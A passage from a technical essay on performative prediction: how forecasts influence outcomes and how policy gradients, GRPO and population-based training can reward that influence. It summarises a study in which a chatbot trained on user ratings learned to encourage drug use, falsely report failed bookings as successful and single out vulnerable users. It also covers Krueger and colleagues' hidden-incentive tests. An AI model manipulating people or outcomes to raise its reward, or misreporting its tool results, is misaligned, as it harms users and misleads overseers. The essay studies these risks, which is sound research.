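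A forecaster sometimes loses nothing by settling at a stable point. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a travel-time forecast, where predicting a long trip puts drivers off and so shortens the trip. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in good weather and rain adds 12, but every minute of predicted delay removes 0.2 minutes of actual delay. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then 40 minutes, which is also performatively optimal. The forecast changes the travel time but not how predictable it is, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering it. By contrast, changing the probability of a single event almost always changes its uncertainty too.

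### When training fails to settle

Suppose the chance of a traffic jam falls by 1.5 points for each point added to the forecast, with a fixed point at 50%. A forecast of 60% makes the true chance 35%. Announcing 35% raises it to 72.5%, and announcing 72.5% lowers it to about 16%. Repeated risk minimisation therefore overshoots the fixed point by more each time. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves towards it, going on average from 60% to 55% to 52.5%.

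*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. In the traffic example, the swings gradually die out if the forecaster announces the average of the last two true chances.

Gradient descent cannot converge when no fixed point exists. In the earlier example of people who take precautions only when the forecast is 50% or more, repeated risk minimisation alternates between 80% and 20% forever. Gradient descent with small steps hovers around 50%, because the forecast rises when it is below 50% and falls when it is above. Such thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin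 that provide extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

Convergence can also fail when the influence is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues use a loss proportional to yθ, where the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is slightly positive and the loss is lowest at −1. Moving θ to −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at 1. The model keeps jumping between the two ends, however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature in θ.

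The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that repeated risk minimisation has no convergence guarantee if strong convexity, smoothness or limited sensitivity fails, and neural network losses are not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) responds by treating the data as depending on the network's predictions and not directly on its parameters, since two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *SPRINT* (2025) instead accepts a weaker guarantee, building on a 2024 convergence result for stochastic gradient descent with non-convex losses. In that setting, one can hope for a point where the supervised gradient is nearly zero on the data the model itself produces, though the model may not be the best available for those data.

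None of these failures reintroduces the influence term. When a forecast swings or hovers, gradient descent is still fitting it to the latest labels. But the forecast may be badly wrong, so leaving out the influence term doesn't by itself make a predictor reliable.

### What low regret guarantees

Regret offers another way to study training that never settles. It measures how much better some alternative would have scored on the outcomes that occurred. Treutlein and Hudson compare the predictor with an expert who sees each forecast p, knows f(p), and may report something else without affecting the outcome. The expert does best by reporting f(p), so under the quadratic rule the average regret for a forecast is 2(p − f(p))². They prove for strictly proper rules, under continuity and boundedness conditions, that average regret tends to zero exactly when average prediction error does.

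Low regret in this sense doesn't require the forecasts to converge. In the bank example, a newspaper that printed 10% one week and 90% the next would have no regret, since both forecasts are accurate. This result depends on holding the outcomes fixed when comparing forecasts. If each alternative forecast were instead scored on the outcomes it would have caused, only performatively optimal forecasts would have low regret.

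Farina and Perdomo use a weaker comparison to prove a broader result, which needs no assumption about how people respond to predictions. If an algorithm's average regret against any single fixed model tends to zero, then picking at random among the models it produced gives a mixture that is approximately performatively stable. Gradient descent on convex losses is one such algorithm. By contrast, a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means no efficient algorithm is known.

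However, a mixture can be stable even when every forecast in it is inaccurate. In the precautions example, forecasts just above and just below 50% form a stable mixture. The event happens about half the time overall, so no single forecast would have done better on the whole record. Yet each forecast is wrong by 30 points on the day it is published, and by Treutlein and Hudson's measure the regret is about 0.18 per forecast and never shrinks. Farina and Perdomo's result rules out a runaway feedback loop, but a reader would also want each forecast to be accurate.

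### Strong influence and the starting point

The classic theorems assume that predictions influence outcomes only weakly. Hardt (2026) studies strong influence in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In his basic model, the average outcome is a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, plus β times the deployed prediction. Here β measures feedback, not smoothness. Positive β makes predictions self-fulfilling and negative β makes them self-negating. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero, and shows that retraining converges exactly when the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ.

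Suppose a video platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. A video's quality alone would lead to 10 minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds 1.5. Without a penalty, the predictions keep growing, from 10 to 25 to 47.5 minutes. With δ = 1, they settle at 20. A video whose quality is worth 5 minutes settles at 10, so the predictions keep the true ratio between the two. But they aren't accurate, since a prediction of 20 leads to an actual watch time of 40. If feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the ratios change too. Oesterheld and colleagues object to penalties of this kind for probability forecasts, because the penalised score is no longer proper and rewards misreporting even where the forecast has no influence.

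In Hardt's model, the effect of the starting point shrinks geometrically as long as feedback stays far enough below 1 + δ, even while the environment keeps changing for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also allows for outside changes and bounds the regret of repeated gradient descent in terms of how much the environment moves. Neither result removes the problem in the bank example, where depositors' reactions create three fixed points. Hardt's basic model has a linear response, which normally has only one.

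Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback if the response is linear and nothing else changes. For example, the company forecasts of 6, 7.8 and 8.88 rise by 1.8 and then by 1.08. The ratio of these increases is 0.6, so one can calculate the fixed point of 10.5 without waiting for the forecasts to reach it.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies without an incentive

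Drift can do more than carry a forecast to the nearest fixed point. Some predictors sample one outcome and announce it instead of announcing probabilities. This is useful for predicting the text of a future speech, for example, because a full list of probabilities would be impossibly long and the single most likely text would be atypical.

Suppose such a predictor announces either A or B each week. A happens 99% of the time after it announces A, and B always happens after it announces B. The predictor ignores its influence and assumes that A has the same unknown chance every week. Each week it samples a value for that chance from its beliefs, announces A with that probability and B otherwise, and then updates its beliefs on the outcome by Bayes' rule. Each announcement that comes true is evidence for the hypotheses that made it likely. If the predictor announces B in a fraction b of weeks,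 B happens in a fraction b + 0.01(1 − b), which is slightly more than b. The evidence therefore always favours B a little more than the predictor's current beliefs do, and in the limit the predictor announces B every week.

B becomes more common because some announcements of A end in B and no announcements of B end in A. The score plays no part in this, even though the result looks exactly like a preference for the more predictable outcome. If both announcements instead failed 1% of the time, they would tend towards an even split. If A failed 10% of the time and B failed 5%, B would end up with two thirds of the announcements. So a shift towards predictable outcomes is not good evidence that training rewards influence.

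The drift can be very slow. A Bayesian predictor that gives every week equal weight would need roughly 10³⁰ times as much data to halve the share of weeks in which it announces A, so its behaviour would depend far more on early luck than on the eventual limit. A learner that moved its estimate 5% of the way towards each new result would halve that share in about 1,400 weeks.

People can speed the process up by treating predictions as advice. Suppose someone cooks on 55% of evenings, eats out on the rest, and asks a predictor each day which she will do. The predictor announces the likelier option, cooking. If she follows the announcement half the time and otherwise does as before, she cooks on 77.5% of evenings. The predictor has become more accurate, so she may come to trust it more. If she follows it on 80% of evenings, she cooks on 91%. The predictions that get confirmed and learned are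 the ones she can and will act on. The learning rule doesn't reward making her predictable, but the predictor and her responses to it together have that effect. If the predictor also learns to anticipate her responses, it may calculate the eventual pattern and announce it immediately, instead of reaching it over months.

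## Which training methods reward a prediction for its effect?

Supervised training leaves out the influence term because the software differentiates the forecast's score against an outcome that it has already recorded. But "gradient descent" also covers methods that announce different forecasts, score each one, and make the better-scoring ones more common. These methods reinforce a forecast that scored well even if it did so by changing the event.

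### Policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward for each action it takes, without being given the right answer. Policy-gradient methods are the branch that adjusts the probability of each action. For a predictor, the action is the forecast. Let π(p) be the probability that a predictor with given parameters announces p. REINFORCE, the basic method, draws a forecast, scores it once the outcome is known, and changes the parameters in proportion to the score times the gradient of log π(p). Forecasts that score better become more likely relative to those that score worse.

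A short derivation gives the average effect of these updates. The expected score is the sum, over all forecasts p, of π(p) · S(p, f(p)). The parameters enter only through π(p), because S(p, f(p)) is simply what forecast p earns on average once it has been announced. The gradient is therefore

Σ ∇π(p) · S(p, f(p)) = Σ π(p) · ∇log π(p) · S(p, f(p)).

The right-hand side is the average REINFORCE update. It follows the gradient of the expected score, including the forecast's influence on the outcome. Computing the update doesn't require f or its slope, because the outcome occurs after the forecast is announced and the recorded score already includes that influence.

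The derivation involves one forecast, one event and one score, so it would not change if a developer made the predictor give no weight to later rewards.

Suppose the newspaper's system prints either 60% or 90% as the chance of a bank run, and training adjusts only how often it prints each. Both forecasts are accurate when printed, but 90% scores better on average (0.82 against 0.52). REINFORCE therefore shifts the system towards 90% until it prints little else, and the bank probably fails.

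How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the influence, because individual scores are noisy. The usual rule of thumb is that a difference stands out once it is twice its standard error. For the two bank forecasts, that takes about 12 weeks of printing each forecast. For the concert, where the best report, 76.7%, beats the honest 70% by only 0.005, it takes about 50,000 concerts with each forecast. The incentive is revealed in both cases, but a concert predictor with a realistic amount of data might never pursue it.

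The range of forecasts the predictor tries also matters. A bank predictor that starts at 10% and tries only nearby values will stop at the lower peak near 3%.

### Learning what each forecast earns

Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning would also lead to the performative optimum. In Q-learning, a system learns to estimate the reward that each possible action will bring. Here the predictor would announce random forecasts, record their scores, and fit a function that estimates the score for any forecast. It would then announce whichever forecast had the highest estimate. For the bank, the system would end up printing 100%. (Before that, the newspaper would have had to print random warnings of bank runs, which is a good reason not to do this.)

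The fitting step can be ordinary supervised gradient descent, with the recorded score as the label. The fitted function only estimates the score that follows each forecast. The incentive to influence the outcome enters when the system picks the forecast with the highest estimated score, so an auditor who looked only at the loss function and its gradient would miss it.

### Methods that add the influence term on purpose

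Some researchers deliberately include the influence term. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes performative gradient descent, which uses this term to find the performative optimum.

The method first takes ordinary gradient steps, deploying the model after each one and recording how the data change. It then estimates how strongly the data respond to the parameters and adds the missing term. In the concert example, forecasts of 50% and 53.2% lead to sell-out chances of 66% and 66.64%. The forecast rose by 3.2 points and the true chance by 0.64, so the slope of f is 0.2. Multiplying this slope by the stake, 4p − 2, gives the influence term. With that term added, training settles at 76.7% instead of 70%.

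For whole models, Izzo and colleagues assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as bell curves whose centre moves with the parameters. Their method in this form also requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is feasible for a small spam filter but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

In one simulation, a seller sets prices for five goods, and average demand for each good falls as its price rises. Repeated risk minimisation treats demand as fixed, so a higher price always seems to bring in more money, and the method sets every price at the maximum. Performative gradient descent measures the fall in demand and finds prices that earn more. In a simulated spam filter, where spammers adapt their emails to the filter, performative gradient descent had a loss roughly 9% lower than repeated gradient descent. In a regression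 problem designed to have a large gap between the stable and optimal models, it reduced the loss more than tenfold.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to populations that take time to adapt. Its stated goal is a model that performs well and "induces a favorable data distribution". For a newspaper forecasting whether a bank will fail, a favourable distribution would be one in which the bank's fate is nearly certain.

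### When the two gradients agree

All of these methods reward a forecast for its effect only if the forecast can influence the event. Suppose the developers train the system on bank runs from past decades and hide the outcomes until it has answered. Its answers can't change those outcomes, so the function f is flat, the influence term is zero, and policy gradients push the forecasts in the same average direction as supervised training.

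*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an exact version for a system that chooses among several options. The system picks option a with probability p_a and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average REINFORCE update is then

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)².

The last sum is the Brier score, written here as a loss, so reinforcement learning and direct differentiation have gradients in the same direction. The last step is valid only if each c_a is constant. If announcing an option could make it the right one, c_a would depend on the choice and the two gradients would differ.

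If past banks in the same position failed 60% of the time regardless of what anyone printed, the newspaper's forecast of 60% scores 0.52 on average and its forecast of 90% scores 0.34. REINFORCE therefore now favours 60%. The two gradients differ only if someone sees the forecast and acts on it before the outcome is settled, and the resulting score is used in training.

### Language models trained to forecast

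Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. The model writes out its reasoning, may search for news, and then states a probability as text. The software can't differentiate the score through sampled words, so policy gradients are the natural choice. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, which fits the forecast to a labelled target. Reinforcement learning optimises the expected reward of all the steps leading to the forecast, so it can also change how the model searches and reasons.

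In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative squared error, −(p − y)², for a forecast p and a label y. For a second set of runs, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from their best model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

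Turtel and colleagues collected Polymarket questions that had already resolved. The model went through them in date order, which imitates learning from a live stream, but its answers could not affect the outcomes. The trades in their profit simulation were hypothetical. A system that placed real bets would move market prices, which other people read, and so would gain some influence over events.

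Other projects have used the same approach. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the forecasting company Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions with a Brier reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses questions that have no fixed list of answers, and adds a bonus for correct answers on top of the Brier-type reward. With the Brier reward alone, a model that gives its answer a low probability gains little from being right, so it has little reason to look for better guesses. The training questions came from published news articles, but if people could read the model's answers before the outcomes were settled, the bonus would also reward the model for naming an answer that its announcement helped bring about.

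*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to search as well as forecast. The training set had 3,965 forecasting tasks, in which the model forecast 1,028 resolved Polymarket events at several dates before each resolved. At each date, it could search only articles available by then. On 230 later events, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version trained on only one date per event had a Brier score of 0.668. These Brier scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures.

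*FutureWorld* is the exception, because its questions are still open when the model answers. Every evening the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's high temperature will fall within a certain range. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, search the web and make forecasts. The next evening the software looks up the outcomes, scores each forecast by its negative squared error and updates the models. It discards questions whose answers it can't find, about 36% of the total over five days. Over eight days of training, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

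Even there, the daily cycle stores the forecasts until the outcomes arrive and has no step that publishes them. Publishing a forecast of Dallas weather wouldn't change the weather anyway, but the project's wider set of questions includes what Google's executives will say on an earnings call, which a widely read forecast might well affect. So the improvements reported in these papers are not evidence that the models learned to influence events, or that they would refrain from doing so if their forecasts were public, because the training never gave them the opportunity.

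### Scoring several forecasts against one outcome

Publishing the forecasts would bring the influence term into plain REINFORCE, but probably not into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Han and colleagues use. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, four in their case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers are scored against the same outcome, so if a published forecast makes the event more predictable, the whole group's scores go up, and subtracting the average removes most of that gain.

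In the concert example, suppose the model samples forecasts of 70% and 76.7%, and the organisers toss a coin to decide which one to publish. If they publish 76.7%, the true chance becomes 71.3%, which is closer to the unpublished 70%, so 70% scores better. If they publish 70%, that forecast is exactly right and again scores better. On average, the group comparison favours the honest 70% forecast by about 0.007. REINFORCE with a single forecast per concert favours 76.7% by about 0.005, because it compares scores from different concerts with different chances of selling out. For the bank forecasts of 60% and 90%, each accurate if published, the group comparison favours neither on average.

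These figures follow from the definitions, and none of the papers tests them. Ye and colleagues' analysis of GRPO assumes that the sampled forecasts are independent of the common outcome given the evidence. Publishing the forecasts would violate that assumption.

The protection is also easy to lose. A forecasting service that learned from its public record would have only one published forecast per event, so it would have no group to compare that forecast with. ReMax, the method behind Turtel and colleagues' best result, subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of a group average. That estimate doesn't include the actual outcome, so a published forecast would still be rewarded for making the event more predictable.

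### Extreme forecasts with an innocent cause

A forecaster trained by reinforcement learning may drift towards 0% or 100% because of how the training scales rewards, according to the papers on resolved questions. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage over the group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts the target. The resulting drift could be mistaken for a predictor exploiting its influence.

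Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, dividing by the spread of the scores trains the model toward a shifted probability. The more the sampled forecasts' scores vary under an outcome, the less weight that outcome's true probability gets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. A small change in the forecast alters the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division therefore cuts the relative weight of the failures fourfold, and the update moves the forecasts toward about 94%. As the forecasts rise, the ratio grows and the target rises further.

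Turtel and colleagues found such a drift. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a risk of extreme forecasts after enough passes over the same data, when a model may be remembering outcomes instead of reasoning about them. Anyone looking for manipulation in a trained forecaster would first need to rule out these causes.

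### Training on user feedback

Chatbots provide better evidence about influence, since their reward can depend directly on how a person reacts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, and the software picked out the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the well-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the badly rated ones less likely.

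The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The other two settings covered advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

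Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In another test of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, but treated other users appropriately.

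Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

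The therapy result illustrates the point of the REINFORCE derivation because each conversation had a single turn. The chatbot received no reward for anything that happened later, but it still learned to give whatever reply produced a good reaction. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm.

The chatbot was rewarded for the simulated user's reaction, so inaccuracy did not in itself lower its reward. A forecaster, by contrast, is scored against an event, and an inaccurate forecast lowers its score even if the forecast influences the event. It also has to affect that event through its readers, who may ignore it, whereas the chatbot only had to please the user rating it. A forecaster therefore usually has a much weaker incentive to influence people, and the experiment provides little evidence of how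 large that incentive would be.

KTO trains on labelled examples, much as supervised learning does. Williams and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with a variant of expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate its own best-rated outputs. Imitation is ordinary supervised learning, but here the model imitated outputs selected according to users' reactions. A forecaster trained to imitate its best-scoring published forecasts would be open to the same problem.

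The main weakness is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic because harmful choices always led to a good experience and often to better ratings. They point to a study with human participants, published the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

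## What happens when whole learners are selected by their results?

Supervised training leaves out the influence term, but a developer can bring it back by running several forecasters and keeping the one with the best results. The simplest version, which the commenter on *Predictors as Agents* had in mind, is to try many random parameter settings and choose whichever performs best.

### Keeping the best of several forecasters

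Suppose five towns each have one bank and one newspaper, and depositors in every town react to forecasts as in the bank-run example. A developer gives each newspaper a system that never learns and prints the same chance of a run every week. The true chances and expected scores below follow from the earlier bank-run function and the quadratic rule.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
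|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.842 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.623 |
| 55% | 53.8% | 0.503 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 0.647 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.865 |

If the trial lasts long enough, the developer keeps the system that forecasts 95%, whose town's bank is in the most danger. Supervised training would have moved the first three forecasts to 10% and the other two to 90%, without comparing their scores.

Luck also matters in a short trial. After a year of weekly forecasts, the 5% and 95% systems would almost certainly both be ahead of the 55% system, but either could rank first. By the earlier rule of thumb, it would take about 3,500 weeks to tell those two apart.

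As with policy gradients, selection favours influence only if the forecasts can affect the events they are scored on. If the systems were scored on an archive from a town where runs happened in 10% of weeks, the 5% system would score best and the 95% system worst.

The note withdrawing the argument of *Predictors as Agents* gives an example of how selection differs from ordinary training. A model can make either of two self-confirming predictions, A and B, and currently gives A 70% and B 30%. A then happens 70% of the time, so the model's probabilities already match the outcomes. Training therefore leaves the split where it is (or lets it drift, probably towards A), even if B is easier to predict well.

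Suppose a developer runs many copies of the model with different splits, each in its own world. If the model's predictions score 0.5 on average when A happens and 0.8 when B happens, a copy with the 70–30 split averages 0.59. A copy that gives A only 10% averages 0.77. Keeping the best copy therefore moves the split towards B, which is the effect the post originally expected from training in general.

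### How population-based training works

Random search is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, but developers can combine selection with gradient descent. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) proposed a widely known way to do this. The method is meant to tune hyperparameters, the settings that developers normally choose before training, such as the learning rate, which determines the size of each gradient step.

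Population-based training (PBT) runs many learners in parallel, starting them with different parameters and hyperparameters. Each learner takes ordinary gradient steps, and the software regularly measures its performance. When a learner has trained for long enough since its last comparison, the software ranks it against the others. In one version, if the learner is in the bottom 20%, the software replaces its parameters and hyperparameters with those of a random learner in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training continues. At the end, the developer keeps the learner with the best performance.

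The gradient steps form the inner loop, and the comparing and copying form the outer loop. The interval is the number of inner-loop steps between two rounds of copying.

Selecting among whole learners can improve a measure that the learners' own gradients don't follow. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners that each have two parameters, both starting at 0.9. Performance is 1.2 minus the sum of the squared parameters, so it is highest when both are zero. One learner's gradient reduces only the first parameter, and the other's reduces only the second. Trained separately, each learner reaches a performance of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its own updates, they reach the best possible performance, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

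*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* also reports applying PBT to English–German translation. The outer loop compared 32 networks by their BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly. PBT scored 22.65 on the final test, compared with 22.30 for a baseline that experts had already tuned heavily.

When a predictor affects its own data, the outer loop can likewise reward an effect that the inner loop leaves out. According to Krueger and colleagues, PBT has more control than most ways of tuning hyperparameters because it copies the parameters themselves, and does so many times during a single training run. Copying the parameters lets it select directly for predictions that change the data.

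The bank example shows how the two loops can work together. Suppose ten towns use forecasters that learn by supervised gradient descent and are scored by the rule that adds a bonus of 1 whenever a run happens. As before, the inner loop settles at 10% or 90%, depending on where each forecast starts. Forecasts of 10% score 0.01 on average, and forecasts of 90% score 0.81. At each comparison, the outer loop replaces two of the low scorers with copies of high scorers, until every newspaper prints 90%. Every forecast is accurate once the inner loop has settled, but selection has left all ten banks with a 90% chance of a run.

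### A supervised test with two targets

Krueger and colleagues built two minimal problems, which they call unit tests, to see whether adding an outer loop reveals an incentive that stays hidden with the inner loop alone. In both, a learner can accept a worse result now for a better one at the next step, so the influence runs through the data channel.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. It has no inputs, and its only parameters are the two predictions. Both numbers have a mean of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, but the variance of y₁ depends on a hidden state. In one state it is σ², and in the other it is zero, so y₁ is exactly 0. The loss is squared error.

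Predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next hidden state is the one in which y₁ has no variance.

Suppose the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Raising the prediction for y₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and lowers the expected loss at the next step by σ². A learner that does this at every step has a lower average loss whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, its average loss falls from 2 to 1.25.

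Gradient descent on the present loss instead moves v, the prediction for y₂, towards 0 in either state, because the average slope of the loss with respect to v is 2v. The lower variance of the next y₁ appears only in the next step's loss, where the software treats y₁ as given data.

With PBT, the outer loop compares learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. If σ² is 1, a learner that keeps predicting 0.55 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 1.30 on that step, while a learner that predicts 0 for both numbers has an expected loss of 2. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of a single step's loss, which is about 2. A single comparison therefore often favours the learner with the higher expected loss, and selection needs many comparisons to have a reliable effect.

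PBT tunes only the learning rate in this test, but even this could help the steering learners. Starting from a prediction of 0.9 for y₂, average gradient updates take about 30 steps to bring it down to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.01, and about 300 steps at 0.001. An outer loop that favours predictions above 0.5 would also tend to favour slow learning rates, because they preserve those predictions. (Krueger and colleagues give the learning rate for this test as 0.001 in one place, but elsewhere say that all experiments started with random rates between 0.01 and 1.)

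### A prisoner's dilemma with the learner's past self

The other test applies reinforcement learning to a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the learner plays against itself one step earlier, so its reward depends on its present and previous actions.

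| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But it also puts the learner in the bottom row for the next step, where either action earns 1 less than in the top row. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step after its first step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

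The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and it doesn't observe its previous action. The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount rate of zero, so it gives no weight to later rewards. Krueger and colleagues intend the learner to be myopic, so it passes the test if it mostly defects and fails if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is harmless in itself, but it represents any behaviour that lowers the learner's immediate reward and changes its future data.

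If the learner defects with probability d at every step, its average reward is −d/2, so it would earn the most by never defecting. REINFORCE with a discount rate of zero still raises d, because defecting earns 1/2 more on the current step than cooperating, whatever the previous action was, and the updates ignore later rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also ran versions in which cooperating doesn't reduce the immediate reward, or even increases it, so a myopic learner has no incentive to avoid cooperating. These baselines help to distinguish a systematic push towards cooperation from randomness or poor optimisation.

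*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* (hidden incentives for ADS), a later post by one of the paper's authors, explains that the test evaluates learning algorithms, not models. A trained language model might cooperate because it imitates behaviour in its training data, and the experimenter would also have to find a way to tell it the goal. In the original experiments, by contrast, the learner starts with a random parameter and learns everything from the test.

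### Which learners failed

Without an outer loop, learners passed both tests almost every time. Learners trained with PBT often failed them when the population was large. Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and with shorter intervals. They had expected both patterns, because a large population is more likely to include an unusually far-sighted learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

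The learners' starting parameters in the prisoner's dilemma suggest how much population size matters. Each learner's parameter is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sigmoid function converts it into a probability of defecting. About 1.4% of learners therefore start out cooperating more than 90% of the time. A population of 10 has about a 13% chance of including at least one such learner, and a population of 100 has about a 76% chance. A population of 1,000 includes about 14 on average.

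The inner loop turns these learners into defectors at a speed that depends on the learning rate. Going from 90% cooperation to 50% takes about 27 average updates at a learning rate of 1 and about 2,700 at a rate of 0.01. These figures are calculated from the definitions, and real updates are noisy. With a short interval, the outer loop can copy a cooperative learner many times before the inner loop changes it much.

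This affects how far the result applies to ordinary uses of PBT. Jaderberg and colleagues used 10 to 80 learners in their reinforcement-learning experiments and found that 20 to 40 were enough for strong, consistent improvements. Populations of 100 or 1,000 are much larger than that, and they take a lot of compute if each learner is a big network. A small population makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a cooperating learner can still arise by chance during training even if there were none at the start.

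### Longer horizons and inherited states

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the failures. One is that the outer loop evaluates a learner over a longer time than the inner loop does. REINFORCE with a discount rate of zero adjusts each action according to the immediate reward. PBT measures a learner's performance after a whole interval of training, so the measurement can reflect the effects of the learner's earlier actions.

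This can't be the whole explanation, because PBT also produced cooperation with an interval of one step. The outer loop then acts after every action and uses only that action's reward. Even with longer intervals, PBT in these experiments uses only the reward on the last step, not the sum of rewards over the interval.

The other explanation is that a learner's present policy is correlated with the state it inherits. For example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma has probably just cooperated, so it is probably in the favourable top row of the table. Its average reward is −0.05, while a learner that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. If both were in the same row, the frequent defector would earn more. PBT compares their rewards without adjusting for the row, so it copies the frequent cooperator.

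PBT overwrites some learners at every comparison, but never more than 20% of the population. Each new copy inherits a state that its predecessor produced. The other learners keep their parameters and inherit the results of their own last action, so the correlation remains even with an interval of one.

In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five learners, an interval of one and no inner loop. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one, A₁, switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 on that step, so PBT copies it over another learner, A₂. On the next step, A₂ defects for the first time and earns 1/2, while A₁ earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. PBT therefore copies A₂ over A₁, which changes nothing because both are defectors.

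The appendix stops there and states that the cycle repeats, but we can work out the rewards for later steps. On the third step, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT replaces one of the defectors with a cooperator. This new cooperator earns −1 on its first step, because it inherits its predecessor's defection, and PBT replaces it with another cooperator. That cooperator earns 0 on the next step, so the remaining defector has the lowest reward and PBT replaces it too. Defection spreads to one extra learner and then disappears, because a defector benefits only on its first step, and after that its own past defection lowers its reward below the cooperators'.

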